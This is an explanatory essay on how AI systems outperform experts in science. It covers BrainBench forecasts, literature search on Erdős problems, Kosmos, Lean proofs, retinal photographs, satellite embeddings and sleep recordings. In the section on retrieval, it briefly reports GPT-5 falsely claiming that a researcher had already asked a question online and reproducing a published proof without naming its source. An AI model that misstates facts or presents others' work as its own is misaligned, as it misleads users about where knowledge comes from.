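The test, called BrainBench, has 200 main cases. Each starts from the abstract (the opening summary) of a 2023 *Journal of Neuroscience* paper. Neuroscientists on the project left the background and methods alone and changed the result, for example by swapping the roles of two brain regions or turning a decrease into an increase. They changed as little as they could while keeping the abstract coherent. The test-taker has to pick the real abstract from the two versions.

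Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists and excluded 31 for failing attention checks, skipping the ratings or admitting to cheating. The rest had ten years of research experience on average. Each judged nine pairs, and the analysis left out any study a participant recognised. Answers in the top fifth for self-rated expertise were right 66.2% of the time. Guessing gives 50%, so the gap between the experts and the models is wider than it looks. If both guess whenever they don't know, the experts' score of 63.4% means knowing about 27% of the answers, and the models' 81.4% means knowing about 63%.

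Nobody asked the models a question. For each version, the researchers calculated the perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a model. If the model gives each token a probability *p*, the perplexity of a text of *t* tokens is

exp(−(1/*t*) Σ log *p*)

A perplexity of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. The version with the lower perplexity counted as the model's choice. Very small differences can decide the choice. Suppose an abstract has 300 tokens and the model gives "increases" a probability of 0.6 and "decreases" 0.3, with everything else equal. The two perplexities differ by only 0.2%.

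The size of the difference served as a measure of the model's confidence. Every model was right more often when its confidence was higher, and the same was true of the experts, who rated their own confidence.

### Memory, wording or many papers

The models might have seen the abstracts during training. Llama 2's training text ended in September 2022 and Galactica's in July 2022, before the journal published any of the studies, but neuroscientists often post a draft online first. If such drafts had helped, the models should have done better on studies from early 2023, which were more likely to have a draft online before the training text ended. Luo and colleagues found no link between a study's date and its difficulty for three of the largest models.

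They also looked for the usual sign of memorised text, a passage that the model predicts easily even though an ordinary compression program can hardly shrink it. The Gettysburg Address showed this sign and BrainBench did not. The check is limited, because most articles known to be in a model's training text didn't show it either. It can detect a passage that a model has processed many times, but probably not one that it has processed once.

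A better check is to train a model on text that cannot contain the answers. Luo, Sun and Love did this in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024), using GPT-2, a small OpenAI design from 2019. They trained it only on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022, which came to 1.3 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of Llama 2's training text. It matched the experts, but only when it used a list of tokens made for neuroscience, which kept more technical terms whole. Larger versions did better. The table also includes two small general models, TinyLlama and Microsoft's Phi-3.

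| Test-taker | Weights | Training text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 171 neuroscientists | | | 63.4% |
| GPT-2, smallest version | 124 million | Neuroscience only | 63% |
| GPT-2, large version | 774 million | Neuroscience only | 72% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | General | 70.5% |
| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | General | 82.5% |
| Average of the 15 models | 6.7 to 180 billion | General | 81.4% |

A model can therefore beat the experts even when its training data could not have contained the answers. The remaining nine or so points of the general models' lead could come from their size, from broader training text or, in principle, from drafts in their training data that contained the answers.

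A test-taker might also spot the false version by its wording, without knowing any neuroscience. To check this, Luo and colleagues gave the models only the sentences with the altered results, and accuracy dropped sharply. When they surrounded the results with sentences from other papers in the same subfield, accuracy fell in between. The models evidently relied on the study's own background and methods, so odd phrasing can't be the main reason for their accuracy.

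The abstracts could still contain a subtler cue, because scientists write them after they know the result and tend to choose background that leads up to it. The models may have learned what kind of finding usually follows a given introduction. The experts had the same introduction, so they could use this cue too, but it would make BrainBench easier than predicting a result from an experimental plan.

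The researchers suggest that models combine many faint and noisy patterns from across the literature. The evidence for this is indirect, since none of the tests traces a correct prediction back to the papers behind it. Further training on the same 1.3 billion tokens raised a Mistral model's score by three points, so exposure to the field helps. The average correlation between models on which cases were hard was 0.75, but the correlation between models and experts was only 0.15. The models seem to use different information from the experts, or to use the same information differently.

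Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, reversed the order of the letters in all the papers and trained GPT-2 again. On a reversed BrainBench, these models did as well as those trained on normal text, and the largest beat the experts. No person could learn neuroscience from reversed text, so the result suggests that a model can find patterns in the papers without processing language as people do. It doesn't show that the patterns are shallow, because the reversed papers contain the same information.

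### Against a lifetime of reading

Llama 3, released in 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, or about 11 trillion words. Someone who read for eight hours every day, at 42 million words a year, would need about 270,000 years to read it all, or roughly 3,900 lifetimes of 70 years. Newer training sets are probably larger.

The neuroscience papers contain 1.3 billion tokens, or about 975 million words, which the same person could read in 23 years. That reader would never catch up, because the papers were published over 21 years and the sample covers only 100 journals, many of them only in part. But a person could read this much in a lifetime, and this text alone was enough for a small model to beat the experts.

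So the models' lead on BrainBench doesn't depend on trillions of tokens. It seems to come from the quantity of material they have absorbed, which covers an entire field. A person could almost cover that much in principle, but never does. Better reasoning is an unlikely explanation, since the models wrote out no reasoning during the test and only assigned probabilities to finished text.

### Later models and other sciences

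Repeating BrainBench on today's leading models would be difficult because their makers keep the weights private and abstracts from 2023 are probably in the training text. Later tests use other questions, and most require the model to answer in words.

In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the answers of representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The simulated effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, which matched or beat human forecasters. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 further, combined it with an agent that searches for papers, and compared the system with 25 experts at predicting which AI research ideas would work better. The system scored 64.4% on ideas about language processing, clearly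 beating the experts, and 63.6% on unpublished ideas, which it can't have seen.

Test-takers do much worse when they have to do more than choose between two options. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. Some are multiple-choice, and others require a number or a description of the outcome. Models scored between 14% and 26%, and experts about 20%. The best model was only about six points ahead of the experts, even though the models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which are far stronger than any in the BrainBench study.

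The experts in this test were also much better at judging which of their predictions were likely to be right. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on outcomes they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The models' accuracy stayed near 20% however predictable they rated the outcome. The apparent conflict with BrainBench may arise because the two studies measured confidence differently. Sehwag and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence, while the BrainBench researchers calculated it from the probabilities the models assigned and warned that asking in words may be less reliable. A model may therefore contain a usable measure of its uncertainty that its own ratings don't reflect.

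In the newest test, *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026), Bansal, Pareja and colleagues had models propose changes to programs for eight prediction tasks. They ran the changed programs and compared the results of 269 changes with forecasts. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or hurt in 82% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in 76%. Both were worse at predicting the size of the effect. The study has no human comparison, so it can't show whether the models outperform people.

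The BrainBench paper guessed that step-by-step reasoning would not help if prediction depends on many noisy signals. Opus 5.5's forecasts of machine learning results did improve with more reasoning, capturing 49% of the variation instead of 35%. Reasoning may help more in machine learning than in neuroscience, though, because the model can work through the code of the proposed change.

### What a forecast is good for

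A forecast is most useful to someone who has many ideas but can test only a few. Bansal and colleagues estimate the benefit with a simple statistical model in which forecasts and outcomes both follow a bell curve. If the forecasts capture a share *R*² of the variation in outcomes, then on average the idea with the best forecast beats the average idea by √*R*² times as much as the best idea does. For Opus 5.5, that fraction is √0.49, or 70%.

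Combining the judgements of experts and models may improve predictions further, because the two groups find different cases hard. Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, weighted each judgement on BrainBench by its confidence, and the combination did better than experts or models alone. They used 100 extra cases written by GPT-4 because the models' lead was smaller on these, and a much less accurate group may add little to the combination.

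Forecasting results leaves much of a researcher's work undone. BrainBench supplied both possible results, whereas a researcher often doesn't know what the possibilities are. A forecast also doesn't explain the result. Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, similarly said of the social science experiments that predicting how people respond isn't the same as understanding them.

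BrainBench also treats the result a paper reported as the correct answer, but some of those results won't hold up when others repeat the experiment. If a field prefers to publish positive results, a model trained on its papers will learn to predict positive results. Luo and colleagues also worry that scientists will drop a study because a model's forecast contradicts their own. Sometimes that would save money, but at other times the forecast may be wrong because the literature is wrong, and the abandoned study would have revealed the error.

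### When the text runs out

This advantage may stop growing if developers run out of new text. Genewein and colleagues report that the computing power used for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year. By a common rule of thumb, the amount of training text should grow with the square root of computing power, so it would have to double every year. It would rise from 15 trillion tokens in 2024 to 960 trillion in 2030, a 64-fold increase that the amount people write will not match. How soon the shortage becomes serious depends on how much unused text is worth using.

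Specialist text is scarcer still. The 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience, which cover two decades of the field's journals, amount to less than 0.01% of Llama 3's training text. A model can learn more from a limited amount of text if the text is chosen carefully. The BrainBench researchers attribute Phi-3's high score to Microsoft's selection of good training data, but selection doesn't produce new findings.

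Models can also write training text, but this takes computing power, and the text may repeat the errors of the model that wrote it. Sehwag's team did something similar on a small scale when they added background notes to their questions. Notes from experts raised accuracy by about three points, while the models' own notes often lowered it. These notes were in the prompt, not the training text, but the same mistakes could also do harm in training.

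Paying experts to write is slow and expensive. The 405 questions took 7,380 hours of expert time and cost $336,000, or about 18 hours and $830 each. If each question and its background came to 1,000 tokens, producing as much text as the neuroscience papers contain would cost about a billion dollars at that rate. The cost might be much lower, because training material wouldn't need as much checking as test questions.

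Genewein and colleagues are more optimistic. They think models may overcome the shortage fairly smoothly by learning from the results of their actions, in simulations and in the real world. That would be slow in neuroscience, where checking a prediction usually requires running the experiment.

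## Knowledge looked up on demand: published answers to Erdős's problems

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who keeps the list of these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had searched the internet and found already published solutions that Bloom didn't know about. Weil deleted the post.

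Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed thousands of questions, some with cash prizes. Bloom began collecting them in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). By the end of October 2025 his website listed 1,105 problems, 685 of them as open. According to The Decoder, "open" on the site means only that Bloom doesn't know of a solution. In a post quoted in eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, OpenAI mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open", which Weil restated less carefully as "previously unsolved".

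Sellke and his colleague Mehtaab Sawhney had asked GPT-5 to look for published solutions, and it gave them references. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, blamed the model for Weil's mistake, writing that it had scraped answers off the internet and regurgitated them as its own.

### An answer in different words

Sawhney and Sellke describe the search in a chapter of Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*, a collection of case studies. GPT-5 found published full solutions to ten problems and noteworthy partial progress on ten more. Half of the collection's authors work at OpenAI, but anyone can look up the references.

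Mathematicians lose time when they don't know a problem has already been solved. As a graduate student, Sawhney worked on one of Erdős's problems and recommended it to other students before he found the solution in a 1976 paper with the unhelpful title "On a problem of P. Erdős". On Christmas morning 2025, two young enthusiasts announced that an AI had solved problem 333. A few hours later, another user of Bloom's site pointed out that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977.

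Problem 515 shows why such papers are hard to find. It concerns entire functions, which are smooth functions of a complex number such as the exponential. For any entire function *f* that isn't a polynomial, Erdős asked whether there is a path to infinity along which the integral of |*f*(*z*)|<sup>−λ</sup> is finite for every positive λ. A 1984 paper contains the answer but mentions neither Erdős nor his question. It studies integrals of e<sup>−*F*</sup>, where *F* is subharmonic, meaning that its value at the centre of a circle is never more than its average around the circle. (Sawhney and Sellke print this definition the wrong way round.) Mathematicians have long known that log |*f*| is subharmonic when *f* is entire. Setting *F* = λ log |*f*| gives

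e<sup>−*F*</sup> = |*f*|<sup>−λ</sup>

so the 1984 result covers Erdős's integral as a special case. There was one more thing to check. Wherever *f* is zero, its logarithm is minus infinity, and some definitions of "subharmonic" don't allow that. GPT-5 pointed to the passages showing that the paper's definition does.

Other solutions were hard to find for different reasons. The answer to problem 1043 is in a side comment between two theorems in a 1961 paper, and most of the argument for it is in an earlier German paper, which GPT-5 translated. For problem 750, GPT-5 found a partial result about a slightly different question and supplied the short step that connected it to the problem.

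A specialist who is shown the 1984 paper can see that it answers problem 515. GPT-5's advantage was being able to look in so many places. Problem 339, for example, comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite. A person who spent 15 minutes reading each of them would take 175 hours, or about a month of full-time work. GPT-5 Pro, a version that reasons for longer, found the solution on its first attempt from a screenshot of the problem's web page.

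Searches that find nothing are also useful as weak evidence that a problem really is open, and Bloom and the mathematician Terence Tao began to post them on the site. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported putting about 700 problems to the company's Gemini model. According to Quanta Magazine, the model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine more.

### How an agent searches

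Retrieval means finding documents outside the model and placing them in its context window. An agent does this in rounds. It writes a query, and a search tool returns a list of titles and extracts. The agent opens the most promising documents, reads them and writes a new query based on what it has learned. When it has enough material, or has used up its budget, it combines the passages into an answer and cites their sources.

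An agent can get past differences in vocabulary by searching repeatedly. For problem 515, it might start with "entire function" and "path to infinity", find a textbook page explaining that log |*f*| is subharmonic, and then search for "subharmonic". A person does the same but reads each page far more slowly.

Many search tools also compare meanings instead of words. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, in such a way that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It does the same to the query and scores each passage by

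**q** · **d** / (|**q**| |**d**|)

where **q** is the query's list and **d** the passage's. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, so it is 1 if they point in the same direction and close to 0 if they have little in common. A passage can score well without sharing a single word with the query. But a high score only means that the subject is similar. Whether the 1984 paper allows minus infinity is something the agent has to find out by reading it.

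Retrieval also lets the user see where an answer came from. A model often can't identify the source of knowledge held in its weights. Bubeck and colleagues describe two computer scientists who asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several faulty arguments, and a false claim that one of them had already asked the question on a website, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof. They then learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier. GPT-5 had apparently reproduced it without identifying the source. When someone asked GPT-5 Pro in a new conversation whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. So it is worth asking a model for the literature on a problem as well as for a solution.

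### Joining two literatures

Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, showed in 1986 that published papers can contain a discovery that none of their authors has made. Some medical papers reported that fish oil helps blood flow more easily and makes platelets less likely to clump and blood vessels less likely to constrict. Others reported the opposite changes in patients with Raynaud's syndrome, in which the fingers and toes lose much of their blood supply in the cold. The two groups of researchers hardly ever cited each other. Swanson combined their findings and suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's. A small trial published in 1989 found that it delayed attacks in patients with primary Raynaud's, but not in those whose Raynaud's came from another disease.

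He called such connections "undiscovered public knowledge". If one literature links A to B and another links B to C, then A may affect C. People can't check all the possible combinations, because a thousand specialities can be paired in 499,500 ways and no researcher reads the literature of more than a few specialities.

Problem 515 has the same structure, with the fact about log |*f*| as the link. Two true statements that fit together prove the conclusion in mathematics but only suggest it in medicine, where the dose may be too small or some other effect may cancel the benefit. A machine that combines findings from biology papers will therefore produce many plausible but false ideas, even if it reads every paper correctly.

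A connection found by AI sometimes leads to further work. The statistician Nikita Zhivotovskiy and his colleagues had proved a theorem about covering a set of points to within a constant factor. When he asked GPT-5 for similar results, it pointed him to a paper from 2000 on optimisation with several goals, which used nearly the same idea under another name. The suggestion looked like an error at first, but the group then extended its theorem and improved on the earlier paper's bounds in an important special case.

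### Fifteen hundred papers in a run

*Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an AI system that searches the literature on a much larger scale and combines what it finds with new data. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research goal. In each cycle, it assigns up to ten tasks to agents that search the literature or analyse the data. It adds summaries of their results to a shared record, which the paper calls a world model, and uses it to choose the next tasks. After up to 12 hours, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites a paper or analysis code.

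In an average run, the agents read 1,500 papers. At 10,000 tokens each, the papers would total 15 million tokens, far too many for a single context window, so the agents have to pass on summaries. A person who spent 15 minutes on each paper would need 375 hours.

The researchers took 102 statements from three reports and asked scientists to check them by repeating the analysis or searching the literature, without seeing Kosmos's code or references. Overall, 79.4% of the statements were accurate. The statement counts in the table are derived from the published percentages.

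| Type of statement | Accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |

Synthesis statements interpret the data in light of the literature, so a discovery would appear there, but two in five were wrong. If each statement relied on one finding from the data and one from the literature, and errors in the two were independent, both findings would have been correct in about 70% of the statements. Errors in those statements would have come from the reasoning that combined the findings. With only 19 statements, however, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%.

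One run shows how such an error can happen. Kosmos analysed chemical measurements from the brains of cooled mice and reached the same main conclusion as the scientists who had collected them, that the cooled brains were recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA. It then argued that the brains were not also making these building blocks from scratch. But the data recorded only how much of each substance was present at one moment, which isn't enough to determine how fast the brain was making it.

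The research groups that worked with Kosmos estimated that a full run did about six months of their work. Mitchener and colleagues calculated 4.1 months by adding up the time for the papers and analyses. More than half of that is the 375 hours for reading 1,500 papers, most of which a human expert would probably have skipped. Kosmos is a product of Edison Scientific, which employs many of the paper's authors. The results are from 2025, so a system built on current models might well do better.

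### The abstraction barrier

Finding and combining papers may not be enough to produce new ideas. Genewein and colleagues describe a hypothesis by their co-author Alexander Lerchner, which they call the abstraction barrier. Models learn from text in which people have already divided the world into concepts such as force, gene and price. Models can recombine these concepts faster and on a larger scale than any person, but according to the hypothesis they can't form fundamentally new ones. If so, reading more papers wouldn't help, because the papers contain the same human concepts.

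They imagine a model trained on as much text as today's models, but text containing only scientific knowledge from before Newton. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

That seems right, but no person living in 1650 could have done it either. People took more than two centuries, and they had telescopes, experiments and one another's mistakes to learn from. A fairer comparison would let the model make measurements too. The example is therefore better evidence for the weaker claim that text alone isn't enough than for a limit on machines. Genewein and colleagues suggest that AI systems may overcome the barrier by learning from raw sensor data and from acting in the world, though the systems would then have to wait for experiments.

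Lerchner's reason for expecting a barrier is more controversial. *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026), his paper on consciousness, argues that physical processes don't contain symbols by themselves. It says an agent with experiences has to divide continuous physics into a finite set of meaningful states before anything counts as computation. If so, a computer can manipulate symbols but can't originate them. Anyone who thinks experience is a kind of computation, the view the paper attacks, will reject this argument. They could still accept the practical point that today's models inherited their concepts from people.

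### Sixty-eight open problems

Mathematics is a good place to look for new ideas from AI because a proof doesn't need a laboratory. In September 2026 Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, published a test based on Bloom's list. Bloom chose problems for their interest and difficulty from the 652 still open (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). He included only those whose solution would merit a paper in a leading journal if a person had written it. The test consists of 68 conjectures, a few of which are parts of the same problem.

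A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, many with larger budgets, and Astra's total rose to five.

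| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problems 74 and 126 every time, but solved the other three only at a cost of more than $300. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem. Astra tried most of the unsolved problems two to five times each, so a somewhat larger budget would not have changed the result much.

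The score may understate Astra's mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean. Lean has a library of standard results, but the model has to prove anything else it needs from first principles. The Lean version of one earlier 18-page AI proof was 1.2 million lines long.

The score also soon looked low. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a page that tracks the 68 problems, lists 17 as solved by 29 October, including Astra's five. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs OpenAI released that month. Bloom had fixed the list beforehand, so the proportion solved isn't inflated by choosing problems after they were solved. The figure doesn't show how many attempts each solution took or what they cost, and people may have solved some of the problems without AI.

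Access to papers may have contributed little. In an earlier test on other open conjectures, giving agents the same kind of library didn't change their accuracy. The models may already have learned the relevant mathematics in training, or finding the right paper may not have been the hard part. Those conjectures were also more obscure than Bloom's selection, so there may have been less literature to find.

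### New proofs and new concepts

These proofs are a different achievement from the one in October 2025, because producing them took more than finding and repeating an answer. A lost solution could exist, as it did for problem 333, but that is much less likely for problems that mathematicians have studied for decades.

It may still have used only existing ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom expect that solutions to most of the 68 would contain important new ideas, but they warn that even a famous problem can be solved by a small change to a known method that everyone had missed. Experts may need a long time to decide which has happened. Lean can't help them, because it checks whether a proof is correct, not whether it is original. The test also uses questions stated in terms people have already defined. A model could invent a concept while solving a problem, but the test doesn't require it.

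Mathematicians have examined the proof whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines more closely than any other AI proof. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that no arrangement has many more such pairs than a square grid. In May 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the conjecture with a construction from algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. The mathematician Timothy Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to one of the field's best journals without hesitation.

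In a comment quoted in ScienceAlert's *Stunning AI Solution For 80-Year-Old Problem Shocks Mathematicians*, Gowers also wrote that many of the ideas were already in the literature, and that to find these an expert would have needed either no hint or a very general one to look something up. The proof therefore resembles Swanson's discovery, though the step between the two literatures was far harder. Bloom gave a similar explanation in The Indian Express' *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*. He said modern mathematicians tend to have depth rather than breadth, so a powerful technique from one field may have uses in another that everyone has missed.

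The proof is therefore evidence against the view that models can only repeat what they have read. It doesn't show that they can get past the abstraction barrier, because it uses algebraic number theory, which humans invented. Most good mathematics by humans also recombines existing ideas. Even if the barrier is real, models could solve a great many open problems before reaching it.

The evidence against the barrier would be stronger if a model invented a definition that mathematicians then used for other purposes. The unit distance proof partly meets this standard, since within weeks Bloom and three colleagues used related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures, about sums and products of numbers. So far, success also seems to depend on the kind of mathematics. Most of Erdős's problems are short questions about numbers, points and networks. Bloom told Physics World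 that, as far as he knew, AI had done nothing interesting in category theory, a highly abstract field where much of the work is finding the right definitions.

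## Sensing: what a model sees in a photograph of the retina

In 2017 researchers at Google reported that a neural network could identify a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Eye doctors look at such photographs every day but did not know of any difference between men's and women's retinas. The models discussed so far learned from text, so they started with what people had already put into words, but this network learned from images and found a difference nobody had described.

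Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained a neural network on about 1.8 million retinal photographs from 284,335 patients (*Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, 2017). The network learned to predict each patient's sex, age, blood pressure and other facts, though the researchers didn't specify which parts of the eye mattered. It had only 22 million weights, and the researchers averaged the predictions of ten versions.

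They tested the network on 12,026 patients from UK Biobank, a British health study, and 999 from EyePACS, an American eye-screening service. None of these patients had been part of the training. In both groups the network had an AUC of 0.97 for sex. The AUC is the probability that, given one man and one woman picked at random, the network rates the man's photograph as more likely to be male. Guessing gives 0.5.

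Judging a single photograph is harder than comparing two, so some later papers overstate this result when they describe it as 97% accuracy. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* (Korot and colleagues, 2021) reports a network with an AUC of 0.93 that got 86.5% of single photographs right.

Poplin's network was off by an average of 3.26 years when estimating age in the British group and 3.42 in the American one. Always guessing the group's average age would have given errors of 7.06 and 8.48 years. Newer models do slightly better. The one in *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* had an error of 2.85 years on UK Biobank.

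Besides age and sex, which a doctor can find out without a computer, Poplin and colleagues tried to predict whether a patient would have a serious heart or circulatory event within five years. The network's AUC was 0.70, about the same as the 0.72 of a standard European risk calculator. But age alone gave 0.66, and the network could read age from the eye, so the photograph may have added little beyond age. The test group had only 150 such events, too few to settle the question.

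### Finding the difference, and teaching it

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, studied what such a network uses. They trained one on 3,306 photographs, then used one program to highlight the areas that most influenced its answer and another to alter photographs to raise their score for "male" or "female". The altered photographs suggested 14 possible differences.

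The researchers measured all 14 in 100 new photographs and found nine of them. They then measured those nine in 400 more photographs and confirmed five. The blood vessels in men's eyes are longer in total and have more branches and more nodes (the points where vessels meet or end). They also cover more of the upper outer quarter of the retina. The fifth difference is a darker ring around the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye.

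All five differences are small. Men averaged 371 nodes and women 327 in the first 100 photographs, but the averages in the larger set were 349 and 333. The sexes overlap so much that, given one man's eye and one woman's, choosing the eye with more nodes would pick out the man only about 58% of the time.

Delavari and colleagues then taught the differences to 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs. The lesson took about 15 minutes and included 50 practice pairs with the correct answers. Before it, the ophthalmologists picked the man's retina in 51.6% of pairs and the others in 52.0%, no better than guessing. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists scored 65.9% and the others 66.2%.

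People chose between a man and a woman, so their scores can be compared with the networks' AUCs. The table also includes *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography* (Munk, Kurmann and colleagues, 2021), a study of ordinary clinic patients, many with eye disease.

| Who judged | Photographs used for learning | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|
| Poplin and colleagues' network | 1.8 million | 97% |
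| Korot and colleagues' network | 84,743 | 93% |
| Munk and colleagues' network | up to 135,667 | 80% |
| Delavari and colleagues' network, on two test sets | 3,306 | 66% and 73% |
| Ophthalmologists after the lesson | 50 pairs | 66% |
| Non-experts after the lesson | 50 pairs | 66% |

People did about as well as the small network the researchers had derived the lesson from. Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage, which suggests the hard part was knowing what to look for. But everyone received both the explanation and the practice, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

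The five differences don't account for the 97%. In *Three-year changes in sex judgment using color fundus parameters*, a Japanese team used measured features such as the colour around the optic disc, the disc's shape and the course of the arteries to predict sex in young adults, and reached an AUC of 0.78. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (2026) acknowledges that it is still unclear what else the best networks use.

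The network probably outperforms ophthalmologists because it was trained on far more photographs than they see. An ophthalmologist who looked at 50 photographs every working day would need about 140 years to see as many as Poplin's network did, and would also have no reason to compare men's eyes with women's.

### Beyond the human senses

AI can have an advantage over people in sensing by finding patterns they miss in images they can see, by reading signals outside the human senses, and by combining many sensors.

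A better signal can make these predictions more accurate. Munk and colleagues also used optical coherence tomography, which scans the retina with near-infrared light to build a three-dimensional picture of its layers. With these scans, the AUC for sex rose from 0.80 to 0.90, and the average error for age fell from 6.3 years to 4.5.

### Sixty-four bytes for a patch of land

Combining sensors is harder, because they produce different kinds of readings at different times. Some satellites photograph the ground in visible and infrared light. Others send out radar pulses, which pass through clouds, or laser pulses, which can measure the height of trees. *AlphaEarth Foundations* (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind model that turns a year of such measurements into a 64-byte embedding for each ten-metre square of land.

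A separate encoder for each source converts its readings into lists of numbers in a common form. The main network then combines the lists for each patch with those from other dates and the surrounding land, and reduces them to the embedding. During training, a decoder had to reconstruct the original measurements from the embedding, given the date and details of how the sensor had viewed the ground. Because the embedding was so small, it could keep only the information most useful for reconstructing all the sources. Other training rules spread the embeddings out so that different kinds of land would get different numbers. They also linked the embeddings to Wikipedia articles and records of species found at the same places.

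To map oil palm plantations, a user needs records of what grows in a few hundred places. A simple program can then give every other patch the label of the recorded patch with the most similar embedding.

Brown and colleagues compared AlphaEarth with other methods on 15 mapping tasks, such as identifying crops and detecting changes in land use. On average, its error was 23.9% lower than that of the best rival on each task. The advantage shrank to 10.4% with ten labelled examples per category and to about 4% with one, so the model still depends on people collecting examples in the field. On evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release into the air, most of the other methods did worse than predicting the average every time. The team assembled the tasks itself, but it used public data and tuned the rival methods to do as well as they could.

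The comparison was with other programs, but no person could do this work on the same scale. The Earth's land has roughly 1.4 trillion such patches. At one second each, a person would need more than 40,000 years to look at them all once. The embeddings for one year fill about 90 terabytes.

### A night of signals

Sleep laboratories record the electrical activity of the brain, heart and muscles, along with breathing. In *A multimodal sleep foundation model for disease prediction*, Thapa, Kjaer and colleagues (2026) trained a model called SleepFM on 585,000 hours of these recordings from about 65,000 people. An eight-hour recording, with up to 23 channels at 128 readings a second, can contain 85 million numbers, which SleepFM reduces to 128.

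The model's first stage of training needed no diagnoses. The model turned each type of signal into a list of numbers, and training brought the list for one type, such as the heartbeat, closer to the lists for the other signals recorded from the same person at the same time. This taught it how the body's signals normally relate to one another. The researchers then used medical records to train it to predict which diseases the sleepers would later develop.

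The C-index is the share of pairs in which the person who fell ill sooner had received the higher risk score. SleepFM's C-index was at least 0.75 for 130 of 1,041 conditions, including dementia (0.85) and heart failure (0.80). These figures look less impressive beside those of a simple model given only a person's age, sex, body mass index and ethnicity. For death from any cause, that model scored 0.79 and SleepFM 0.84.

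The next table compares average AUCs for predictions over six years.

| Type of disease | Age, sex, body mass index, ethnicity | Sleep signals only | Sleep signals, age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurological | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Mental | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Circulatory | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Tumours | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 |

Sleep signals improved predictions most for diseases of the brain and, on their own, did not improve them for tumours. SleepFM's AUC of 0.90 for prostate cancer probably depends heavily on information about which patients were older men.

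Predictions were most accurate overall when they used all the signals together. Brain activity was the most useful signal for mental and neurological diseases, the heart signal for circulatory ones, and breathing for respiratory and metabolic ones. Most of the people in the study had gone to a clinic because of suspected sleep problems, so the results may not hold for the general population. The researchers also did not ask doctors to make the same forecasts.

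### A sense for program code

A digital mind might also have senses for things that involve no light or sound. Sotala takes this idea from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a sense mainly detects what stays the same when appearances change. A blue cup reflects different wavelengths at noon and under a yellow lamp, but people see it as blue both times because their visual system corrects for the lighting before they are aware of it.

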